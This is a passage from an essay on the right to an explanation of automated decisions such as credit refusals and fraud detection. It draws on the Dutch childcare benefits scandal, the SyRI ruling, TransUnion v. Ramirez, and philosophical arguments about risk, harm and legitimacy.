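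In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped childcare benefit payments to a group of families who used the same childminding agency. Families asked for an explanation, and some went to court. The National Ombudsman took up the cases of 232 families and in August 2017 criticised the authority's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh. In 2019, parents who requested their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, more than six years after the payments stopped.

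By any reasonable standard, these parents had suffered actual harm in 2014, so they met the harm trigger, but the authority still gave them no explanation. A right to ask for one is of little use if the institution can answer with blacked-out pages and face no penalty. This is a good argument for something like the European presumption that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence.

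Earlier explanations would not have prevented all of the harm, though. The authority picked the 232 families because it suspected their childminding agency, and the risk model does not account for that choice. Much of the damage also came from a rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small gap in their paperwork. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019. A parent who learned exactly why officials had selected her file would still have faced the bill. But parents, lawyers and journalists could have compared explanations, and might have noticed much sooner how often nationality came up.

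The redress is slow as well. The government told parliament in a progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), published by 1848.nl, that it had finished nearly all of the individual assessments, but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as damage to their health. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the end-of-2027 target. Parents can get an offer about three times faster through a government website, yet four in five choose the foundation, where they can tell their story.

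Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, expects to miss the target and estimates that another year of redress would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Nobody can say how much of that an explanation in 2014 would have saved, but the figure gives some sense of how expensive it is to reconstruct thousands of people's losses long after the event.

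### Harm that nobody can undo

Money cannot make up for some of the Dutch losses. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2021. Its comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal caused additional removals, so the figure does not measure how many children were separated from their parents because of a false accusation. For any child who was, an explanation and a payment came too late. The government told parliament in a letter, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), that it is still working on measures for these young people.

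Demanding an explanation only after harm has occurred can still protect other people when a system makes the same mistake repeatedly. A single crash, for example, can lead NHTSA to a defect in thousands of cars before their drivers are hurt. But this makes everyone else's safety depend on harm to the first victims. The explanation also comes too late if the harm reaches everyone at once, as it could if an agency ran a faulty program over all its files in one night.

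It would be better to require the explanation when the decision is made and to suspend the consequences until the person has received it. If the Dutch authority had been obliged to give proper reasons before it collected any money, a family could have disputed the debt while it still had its home. The applicant's notice may likewise arrive in time for her to correct her file before she loses the flat. The law would then require an explanation before the worst harm occurs, treating the adverse decision as a warning of it.

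### Harm that nobody notices

People cannot complain about a harm they do not know of. A borrower whose credit file contains someone else's debts may be charged a higher interest rate and still be glad to get the loan, because she does not know about the error.

The American rules suggest a partial remedy, which is to require an explanation after an event that the deployer can see. A bank knows whom it has refused, and a car company often knows when an airbag has gone off, so the victim does not need to discover anything. This works badly when there is no visible event. For example, an employer may never show a job advertisement to a woman, or a bank may lend to everyone but charge some people too much.

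Small losses raise a related difficulty, because people who notice them may not act. If a faulty model overcharges 100,000 borrowers by €20 each, they lose €2 million in total, but few of them would sue over €20. If the right to demand an explanation depended on how much each person lost, the bank could keep the money. The usual solution is to let someone act on the combined losses. European law allows consumer bodies to bring representative actions, and a regulator can demand an explanation on behalf of all the borrowers. However, the consumer body or regulator must first learn of the overcharging, and borrowers who don't think €20 is worth pursuing are unlikely to report it.

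### Proof before the explanation

A rule that requires harm can be circular, like one that requires suspicion, because our applicant may need the explanation to prove that the bank wronged her. She can easily prove that she lost a deposit, but it is much harder to prove that she lost it because of another woman's missed payments.

Lowering the standard of proof helps claimants. Under the European rules on products, a claimant with a plausible case can get access to the manufacturer's files, and showing that a defect is likely can be enough if the technology makes certainty unattainable. But a refusal letter contains almost no evidence of an error, whereas a fire leaves traces that make a claim plausible. If a court accepted the letter alone as plausible evidence, it would in effect give everyone who is refused a right to an explanation.

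Regulation B openly requires no proof of harm, so applicants do not need an explanation to show that they are owed one. American lenders have operated under this rule for half a century. However, banks must also give reasons to applicants who were correctly refused and have lost nothing, which is the work that waiting for harm was supposed to avoid.

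## Demands made because harm is likely or feared

Regulation B helps our applicant only after the bank has made a decision about her. Suppose she has not applied yet. The bureau has put another woman's missed payments in her file, but no lender has looked at it. If she never needs credit, the mistake may never harm her. One could still argue that she can demand an explanation now, either because the risk already harms her or because an explanation might prevent harm later.

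### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Philosophers test the idea that risk is harmful on "pure" risks, which never result in the feared outcome and which the person at risk never learns about. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Beth has plausibly wronged Adam, but it is less clear that she has harmed him, if harm means a setback to his legitimate interests. Whether she has harmed him matters in practice because many people think only victims of harm are owed compensation.

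Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk can be a harm because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. A loan applicant, for example, would prefer a clean file to one that might lead a lender to reject her. On this view, thwarting that preference makes her worse off even if no lender ever sees the file.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing people to risk can reduce their autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker loses that path as a safe option even if she happens to go another way. Likewise, a woman with a corrupted file has fewer safe ways to borrow, whether or not she wants a loan.

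Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, appeals to dignity, arguing that deliberately endangering someone can deny her moral worth. But Placani defends this only for risks imposed intentionally, without consent and with the aim of causing harm. A careless credit bureau does not aim to cause harm, so the argument would not help our applicant.

Rowe objects that a mere probability cannot interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose Beth fires a revolver at Adam, believing she has loaded one of its six chambers with a live round, but the round is a blank. The one-in-six risk exists only in her mind. If the risk is instead a fact about the world, it is hard to say when the harm begins. Rowe imagines a machine that spins twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. If someone looking after Adam's interests knew that another number would come out, they would pay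 nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that there is no risk in Rowe's example. He takes an objective probability to be the best judgement anyone could make from all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the best judgement is that the gun will not fire. He compares real risks to temperature, which can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not the runner knows how hot it is. This deals with Rowe's example, but it also implies that, if someone could in principle predict everything, every risk that came to nothing was zero all along and there would be no pure risks.

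Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, raises a problem for the view that a risk of harm is itself a harm. Suppose two people get the same electric shock, which harms each of them by 100 units. One had faced a 50% chance of it and the other a 25% chance. If those risks were also harms, of 50 and 25 units, the totals would be 150 and 125, yet the two people seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein's solution is that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes the first person only 50 units worse off than she already was, and the second person 75. This problem also arises in credit decisions. If two women each lose a €1,000 deposit because of mixed-up files, it would be odd to pay one of them more because her file had been more likely to go wrong.

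The critics' case seems stronger. Even Zhou, who defends an account based on people's desires in *Undesirably risky affairs*, admits that the account is widely unpopular. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) concludes that if liability requires harm, then imposing a risk, in the sense of a statistical frequency, should be neither a civil wrong nor a crime.

Our applicant does not need to win this argument, though. An inspector can ask to see a building's wiring before it has hurt anyone, because that is when asking does the most good. Rowe and Bowen both accept that it can be wrong to expose someone to a risk even if the risk does not harm her. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been harmed. He illustrates this with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of two balls, one lying at the bottom of a hole and the other balanced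 on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a slight breeze would dislodge the second.

A bureau that matches files by name alone is more likely to confuse two people than one that also checks address and date of birth. A customer can't tell which method is used for her file. There is no decision to explain yet, so strictly speaking she needs a description of the system and a copy of her data.

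A right not to be exposed to risk needs a threshold, because almost everything people do exposes somebody to some risk. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how far it would depart from the normal course of events. In practice, courts have had to set the threshold.

### False terrorist alerts in credit files

*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) points out that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement for suing over carelessness. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar requirement to mistakes in credit files.

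From 2002, the credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses an extra check of their customers against the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. By 2011, the software put an alert on a customer's report whenever her first and last names matched a name on the list, without comparing any other information. That February, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The salesman refused to sell it to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The copy he received did not mention the alert, and he learned of it from a separate letter. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

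Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The two sides agreed that it had sent none on the other 6,332. A jury awarded each person about $7,337, more than $60 million in total, and an appeal court reduced the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court.

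Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter kept in a desk drawer. The 6,332 people whose alerts had not been sent argued that TransUnion might have released the alerts at any moment. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him for damages if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely.

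The Court did allow a person who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm to seek an injunction, an order that makes the other side prevent the harm. It also left open whether distress about a known risk could count as a harm. But the 6,332 people had not shown that lenders were likely to request their reports, or even that they themselves knew about the alerts.

After the ruling, the Fair Credit Reporting Act still entitles our applicant to request all the information in her file without giving a reason, but the right is harder to enforce. Everyone except Ramirez also lost the claim that TransUnion had disclosed the alerts in the wrong format, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened the letters or would have corrected a file if the letters had been clearer. A bureau that answers requests badly therefore faces less legal risk from customers who have not yet lost anything.

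Justice Thomas, who dissented, thought people could always sue over the breach of a duty owed to them personally. He also described an earlier case, in which Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion in 2005 after its software confused her with a woman 27 years younger. She won, and the jury added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began requiring exact name matches and calling them "potential" matches, but it still did not compare dates of birth. Before Ramirez went to buy a car, there was already good evidence that the system would keep labelling innocent people as possible terrorists.

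### A secret model for finding welfare fraud

The Hague District Court (2020) was more receptive to a claim based on risk. The case concerned SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI could link 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. It gave a person points for each risk indicator that applied, and more for rarer indicators. Analysts reviewed those who scored above a cut-off and could issue a "risk report", which marked someone as worth investigating. The government could keep the report for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it, although the person could ask to have the register checked.

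Several civil society groups, two writers and a trade union asked the court to stop the system. They challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and their case did not depend on finding someone the system had falsely accused.

The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies in existing records. But it would not disclose the model or the indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges found that they therefore could not check this description or tell whether the government had dealt with the risk that SyRI would make biased links to low social status or an immigrant background. Until then the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Staff did look for false positives before issuing a report, but nobody outside could see how they made the final selection.

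The court weighed all this under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, and it did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But it found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed, and that the person could hardly mount a defense without knowing how the system had reached its result. The judges also wanted an independent check before each project on whether the government needed so much data. They held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough and had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

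The two courts disagreed about risk less than their results suggest. The Dutch claimants wanted to stop a system, and American courts can also grant injunctions against serious risks. The Dutch judges were not considering risk alone, because the government had already intruded on people by processing their data.

The greater difference is which side the gaps in the evidence counted against. The 6,332 Americans lost partly because they had not traced where their reports went. In The Hague, the government had the missing evidence, and the court held its refusal to disclose it against the government. The Dutch approach suits our applicant better, because the bureau knows how it matches files and she does not.

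### Evidence that makes a risk credible

A measured error rate is the most direct evidence of a credible risk. Suppose an auditor compares 2,000 of the bureau's files with the original records and finds another person's debts in 30 of them, or 1.5%. Of the 200 people in the sample with common names, 12 have such a file, or 6%, compared with 1% of everyone else. Our applicant's case for an explanation is much stronger if she has a common name, and the bureau shouldn't be able to answer her with the overall average. The auditor should also record how many of the errors would change a lending decision.

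A near miss can also justify demanding an explanation. In Kavanaugh's example, the reckless driver owes no damages to the woman ahead of him, but a police officer who saw him swerve would have good reason to stop him. A credit bureau has a near miss whenever its staff remove a stranger's debt from someone's file before a lender sees it. Usually only the bureau knows about these corrections, so a regulator may have to demand records of them.

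Evidence that a system uses a forbidden input can make a risk of harm credible before anyone has measured the results. If a leaked document showed that the bureau scored people by country of birth, its foreign-born customers would have good reason to ask how that affected their scores. A demand based on a proxy for a forbidden input should require more evidence. For example, a critic might show that living in a certain postcode correlates closely with ethnicity and that the score drops sharply for people who live there.

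Conflicts of interest are weaker evidence, since an organisation can have a motive to do wrong and still behave well. They matter most when they affect the people meant to catch mistakes. The committee that advised on SyRI projects consisted of agencies with an interest in fighting fraud, and its advice was not binding. The inspectorate that analysed the data could also join a project as one of the agencies looking for fraud.

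In some American discrimination cases, a statistical disparity is enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute this partly to how severe and common some kinds of discrimination are, and partly to a moral judgement that they are repugnant. A disparity in lending no longer violates Regulation B on its own, but it can still be evidence of a problem.

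Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It approves 420 of the men (70%) and 220 of the women (55%). If the bank had approved men and women at the same rate, about 256 of the 640 loans would have gone to women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times. With only 60 men and 40 women, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

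The bank might reply that the women who applied had lower incomes, which it may properly take into account. To check this, someone needs to compare men and women with similar incomes:

| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 320 of 400 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Lower income | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| All | 420 of 600 (70%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

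Income explains more than half of the gap. Among better-off applicants, the bank approves men and women equally often, but among lower-income applicants it approves women less often. At the men's rate, 125 of these lower-income women would have got loans instead of 100. Chance would produce a difference of this size roughly one time in 25, so it is much weaker evidence than the original gap. It is still a fair reason to ask the bank what else differs between the lower-income men and women. Perhaps more of the men have held a bank account for many years, which earns extra points.

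The figures do not show that the bank has wronged any particular woman. It refused 150 of the lower-income women, and at the men's rate it would still have refused 125. So about one in six of the women refused may have lost a loan because of whatever caused the gap, but the totals don't show which ones. It makes sense for the bank to explain the pattern first. If it has no good explanation, each of the 150 has a credible reason to ask why she was refused.

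### Fear without evidence

The refusal of our applicant's two friends is very little evidence that the bank marks down applicants from her street. If the bank refuses 36% of all applicants, as in the example above, it would refuse her and both friends by chance about one time in 20. Neighbours may also be more likely to mention a refusal than an approval.

The best argument for giving her an explanation anyway is that she has no way to collect better evidence. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes that AI systems are opaque and that people often don't know when one is affecting them. It adds that when harms occur they may come very quickly and on a huge scale. If people had to prove a risk before they could ask about it, the most secretive companies would have the least to explain. Fear can also be costly even if it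 is groundless. Someone who is sure that the bank dislikes her street may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. (The EU has gone some way towards accepting such demands, since the right in Article 86 of the AI Act depends partly on what the person herself considers an adverse impact.)

On the other hand, most fears will be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people ask because they fear the bureau has mixed up their files, and it has done so in 15 cases, matching the auditor's 1.5%. Its staff would then answer 985 people whose files contained no such mistake, while the other 15 might wait longer for a correction. The 985 may be glad of the reassurance. But staff who mostly send reassurance will be tempted to use a standard letter, and may stop looking properly for the 15 real mistakes.

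Some people will demand an explanation for strategic reasons. A competitor might want to reconstruct the scoring scheme, and a fraudster might want to know which details to fake. The Dutch government defended secrecy on grounds like these. This defence is fairly weak for much of a credit score, since an applicant who learns that missed payments count against her can only respond by paying on time. It is stronger for facts the bank can't verify, such as what she plans to spend the money on.

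A more serious objection is that some people complain more readily than others. A right based on feared harm helps those who, like Kyle Behm's father, know their rights and feel able to use them. People who trust the bank, or are afraid of annoying it, may say nothing even if their files are wrong, and hiring more staff to answer requests would not help them.

A regulator could make up for some of this by treating complaints as leads. If 300 people in one district complained, the regulator could compare refusals there with refusals of similar applicants elsewhere. The comparison would either make the risk credible or give people, including those who had never complained, a good reason to stop worrying.

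Fear alone could still entitle our applicant to see her own file, where she might recognise that the missed payments are not hers. It seems fair to require more evidence than two friends' refusals before making the bank investigate how it treats her whole street.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, is meant for dangers that nobody can measure well yet. Its moderate form holds that uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage does not justify delaying measures to prevent it. Under this principle, a bureau with a new scoring model would have to show how the model works before using it on anyone, even if no customer could point to a mistake.

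The judges in the SyRI case similarly held that the state has a special responsibility when it applies new technology, partly because people find it difficult to gauge how such a system affects their private lives. They adapted this principle from a European ruling about storing DNA profiles. They did not wait for proof that SyRI discriminated, because the model's secrecy would have made it very hard to obtain.

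But precaution also carries risks. The Dutch government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. Without SyRI, some of that fraud may have gone undetected, although the claimants argued that SyRI projects had achieved nothing. Similarly, if a credit bureau holds back a more accurate model until it can explain every score, lenders using the old model will go on turning away people who would have repaid. Applied strictly, the precautionary principle would rule out both models, since either could do serious harm.

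When harm is only feared, it makes sense to compare the dangers of using a model now with those of waiting for an explanation. A delay of a few weeks is usually easier to put right than a false accusation of fraud, so there is a good case for demanding an explanation of a fraud-detection model before anyone uses it. The case is weaker for a model that only decides who gets a store card.

Some precautions carry very little risk. TransUnion could have compared dates of birth whenever it had them, which would have distinguished Sandra Cortez from the woman on the Treasury's list. A regulator who had asked in 2002 for a one-page description of how the software matched people would have seen that it compared only names.

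## Whether an explanation is owed without harm or suspicion

Suppose the applicant's file is correct, the refusal has not harmed her, and no one has reason to suspect a mistake. She would still like to know why the bank turned her down. An American bank would have to tell her, but perhaps only because Congress passed a law requiring it. Several philosophers think powerful institutions owe explanations to the people subject to them even when nothing has gone wrong.

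*The Right to Explanation*, by Kate Vredenburgh, makes the most developed argument, and one example it uses is the school system in Washington, D.C. In 2009, only 8% of the city's eighth graders (about 13 years old) were performing at grade level in maths. The city brought in IMPACT, a teacher evaluation model developed by Mathematica Policy Research, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

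Bax did not point to a mistake in anyone's score when she asked her question, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues would normally expect her to. She could hardly have found one if nobody could tell her where the scores came from.

### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions:

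- It protects a weighty interest that many people have and that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

These conditions concern people's general situation, not any one decision. So if they hold, a teacher the city dismissed for good reason has the same right to an explanation as one it dismissed by mistake.

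The interest here is informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. Our applicant might object to losing points for moving house, pay on time for a year before she reapplies, or tell the bureau that a debt is not hers. These abilities support one another, since she gains little by spending a year qualifying for a loan if the bank may then refuse it because of an error she cannot correct.

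Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty in hierarchies that people cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and those who make the rules may not know what the people below them need. The people below may also not know what the rules are. An institution can be unavoidable because it has the power to coerce people, as a court does, or because it distributes something they can't reasonably do without. A bank can be unavoidable in the second way, at least where people need credit to buy a home or pay for an education. The bank could not then refuse our applicant an explanation just because she chose to apply.

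In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. on a charge nobody will name, and he is executed a year later. He didn't know the rules, so he couldn't have avoided the offence, and he can't contest the charge. Most people accept that a punishment is legitimate only if the person had a chance to avoid it. Vredenburgh argues similarly that competition for scarce benefits is unfair if some competitors know how to qualify and others have to guess.

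A refused loan is much less serious than an execution, and the argument weakens as the stakes fall. Vredenburgh accepts this and recognises no right to an explanation of low-stakes decisions, which might include a refused store card. So people can still demand an explanation only if the decision is important and the institution is one that people cannot avoid. But a regulator could establish both conditions once for all mortgage lenders, whereas each applicant would have to show harm or grounds for suspicion in her own case.

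Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies, such as the one Kafka describes, as much as to algorithms, because the threat to self-advocacy is opacity. The argument therefore avoids the objection that people are stricter with machines than with one another, but it also means that a great many institutions would have to explain their decisions.

### General rules and free experts

Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it to have a say or correct a mistake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If the agency had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have known what to consider. American agencies therefore have to give reasons when they propose a rule. To plan, people instead need to know what generally leads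 to the result they want.

Our applicant's bank might tell everyone it turns down that it does not lend to people with scores below 600 because too many of them default. It might add that missed payments lower the score most, and that people who have missed payments usually qualify after paying on time for two years.

Vredenburgh settles for general statements like these because of a dilemma about cost. A short explanation may omit what a person needs, while a full one is useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would help, but the bank would have to collect more data about people, document its decisions in detail and pay staff to write everything up. By giving general rules, the bank can still use a complicated model to make decisions and explain them in simpler terms.

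An Australian case shows that knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to find an error in it. The government used an algorithm to detect people who had been overpaid benefits, which depended on their income in each fortnight. The algorithm spread a person's yearly income evenly across all fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and might send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people like her could see what was wrong without an individual explanation.

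This works because the rule itself was faulty. To find a mistake in her own data, a person still needs to see her file.

Vredenburgh would also give people free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications in a pilot programme, people received denial notices that read "failure to cooperate". Before, they could ring a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that nobody could see from their own case alone. If thirty people with common names came to the same adviser with files containing strangers' debts, the adviser would probably suspect the bureau's matching software.

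The explanation owed under this right would depend on the decision. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, Vredenburgh would ban systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. For high-stakes benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough. In some areas, Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation is owed only when something triggers it, and defends the American practice of requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal but employers to justify their hiring only when the statistics look discriminatory, on the grounds that one lender's refusal usually matters more than one employer's.

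How much our applicant needs a personal explanation also depends on the market. If the government made banks use several different scoring models, she would have less need for an explanation of any one score, because she could qualify under another. She would need one more in Germany, where so much depends on SCHUFA's score.

### What institutions owe the public

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person a decision affects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful also owe explanations to the political community. Power here means being able to shape other people's lives when they can't shape yours in the same way. Besides using power for good ends, the powerful must follow proper limits and procedures and have the community's authorisation.

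Citizens must therefore be able to check all this, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. If a state always pursued good ends but never let anyone find out whether it kept to its own rules, its citizens might have nothing to complain of, but they could not know that, and they would have no control over the people governing them. If publicity is part of legitimacy in this way, it makes no sense to wait for suspicion before explaining decisions, because secrecy can prevent anyone from forming a well-founded suspicion.

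Software makes the problem worse by concentrating power. Several American jurisdictions use COMPAS, a secret algorithm from the company Northpointe, to help decide whether to detain people before trial. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through courts or legislatures.

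It is harder to say how far this extends to lenders. Lazar exempts choices that are properly a person's own, such as some gifts and close relationships, and a small bank might argue that lending its own money is such a choice. A credit bureau that most banks rely on looks much more like Northpointe. Even then, the explanation would go to the public, including our applicant, and might not cover her own refusal.

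Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks it may be an advantage if government systems don't tell individuals how to get a different decision. If a child-protection algorithm told a mother what she must change to keep her child, such as her drinking or where she lives, she would have little choice but to obey and no way to question the advice. Such guidance can increase the state's power over people even as it helps them get what they want. Pamuk would instead have governments justify whole systems by standards set through politics, so that the public can dispute how the systems distribute benefits and burdens. The worry is less serious for loans, but a bank that tells people how to live in order to borrow also gains some influence over them.

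### Trust and consideration

An explanation may also be part of what makes a customer's consent valid. When our applicant gives the company her data, it cannot describe every later use because it doesn't yet know what its systems will find. Kim and Routledge conclude in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that her consent is incomplete unless she has some assurance that she can trust the company. They think a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards provides that assurance in a way nothing else does.

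One of their examples is the Apple Card. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband both applied for one. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, later said that it did not make decisions based on factors like gender, but did not explain how it had set her limit.

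Kim and Routledge distinguish a remedial explanation, which a company owes someone it has harmed or wronged, from an updating explanation, which lets a customer decide whether to withdraw. Hansson could ask for a remedial explanation if the company had wronged her, but any customer could ask for an updating explanation, harmed or not, because it informs their continued consent. This argument from consent is weaker for a credit bureau, which may hold data about people who never chose to deal with it and cannot easily leave.

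Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, both in what they believe and in how they act on it, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. A bank officer who follows a score without knowing what it reflects may not have considered our applicant properly, even if the score is right. The duty applies when the bank chooses and uses the system, so the bank could breach it even if she never asks a question. This supports avoiding opaque systems more directly than it supports sending her a letter of explanation.

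### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms all citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each of these rights is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what matters.

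If our applicant wants an accurate file, a right to inspect and correct it may be enough. If she wants to know that the bank treats women fairly, a regulator can compare its refusals of women and men. A right to an explanation will not help her if the bank's model is so complex that nobody can say why it refused her. Even a clear explanation may not help her much. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) imagines a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was insufficient and her debts were too high for her income, but who has no evidence with which to challenge that explanation. The paper argues for giving people access to such evidence before they go to court.

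Vredenburgh replies that evidence is often useless to someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision, as Kyle Behm's "red" score shows. Neither proposal seems sufficient without the other. Our applicant needs the file to see that the missed payments are not hers, and the reasons to see that those payments mattered to the decision.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object to singling out automated decisions, because people do not demand the same justification for other policies that rest on social and natural science. For example, a health ministry may decide who gets a vaccine first by using a statistical model that few patients could follow. Vredenburgh can answer that the right to explanation covers every opaque institution that people cannot avoid, but the cost of such a broad right is harder to defend.

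Their most important concession is that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. One example is the faulty data transfer that deletes our applicant's income on its way to the bank's model. Her file at the bureau would show no error, and the bank's overall figures might barely change, so she would discover the fault only if someone told her that the model had treated her as having no income. A mix-up that put another woman's missed payments in her file is different, because she could find it by inspecting the file.

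Nobody knows how common such faults are, partly because people do not find them without explanations. Even if the faults are rare, explanations may be owed. Few people need a court to review an unlawful detention, but the right to ask for a review is still worth having. A refused loan is much less serious, so the comparison supports a duty to explain refusals only if explaining them takes fairly few resources.

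Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that a public body respects people's agency by giving them adequate reasons. If they are right, an explanation is not superfluous even when it corrects nothing. They also fear that inscrutable algorithms will gradually shrink the part of public life that humans can explain.

Huang and Grote (2026) make a more practical reply in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Critics would have experts study a system's effects on society, or have independent institutions certify it as they certify medicines. Either might work well, but the individual would have to wait for someone else to act for her. Huang and Grote want her to have some power of her own, though they admit that she may need a caseworker to use it and that well-placed people may learn to exploit the information.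 They leave open how much cost is tolerable, and much of the disagreement between Vredenburgh and the critics is about that question.

Some critics of transparency do not object to giving reasons. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) think an algorithm should be able to help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this serves fairness, planning and contestation better than transparency does. On this view, the bank would have to defend its pass mark to our applicant, which is close to what Vredenburgh asks for.

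### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations could help people assess fairness, protect their autonomy and detect wider social harm, but doubts that automated systems can supply the kind they need. In a complex model, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors made a difference. Even when someone can identify them, that may not explain why they matter. A long loan history, for instance, might count because it indicates responsible use of credit, or only because it goes along with being rich.

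To find out which, our applicant would have to ask for reasons, and software has none. Taylor compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company has reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Finally, a right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries faced in the past. Taylor thinks the right could still be justified, but only by a very strong argument.

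Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their results. If a lender's system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, whether or not anyone can find out why. In our applicant's case, a bad pattern of outcomes would trigger the response, and the regulator might restrict the system without explaining anything to her.

This is attractive when a model is beyond understanding, but less so when the company just keeps quiet, because it would then escape a demand for reasons by refusing to give them. The people who set the bank's pass mark at 600 can say why they did so, however complicated the scoring is. Outcomes are also weak evidence about individuals. The bank's figures on lower-income women, for example, could not show which of them had lost a loan because of the unexplained gap. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes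 would serve fairness and autonomy.

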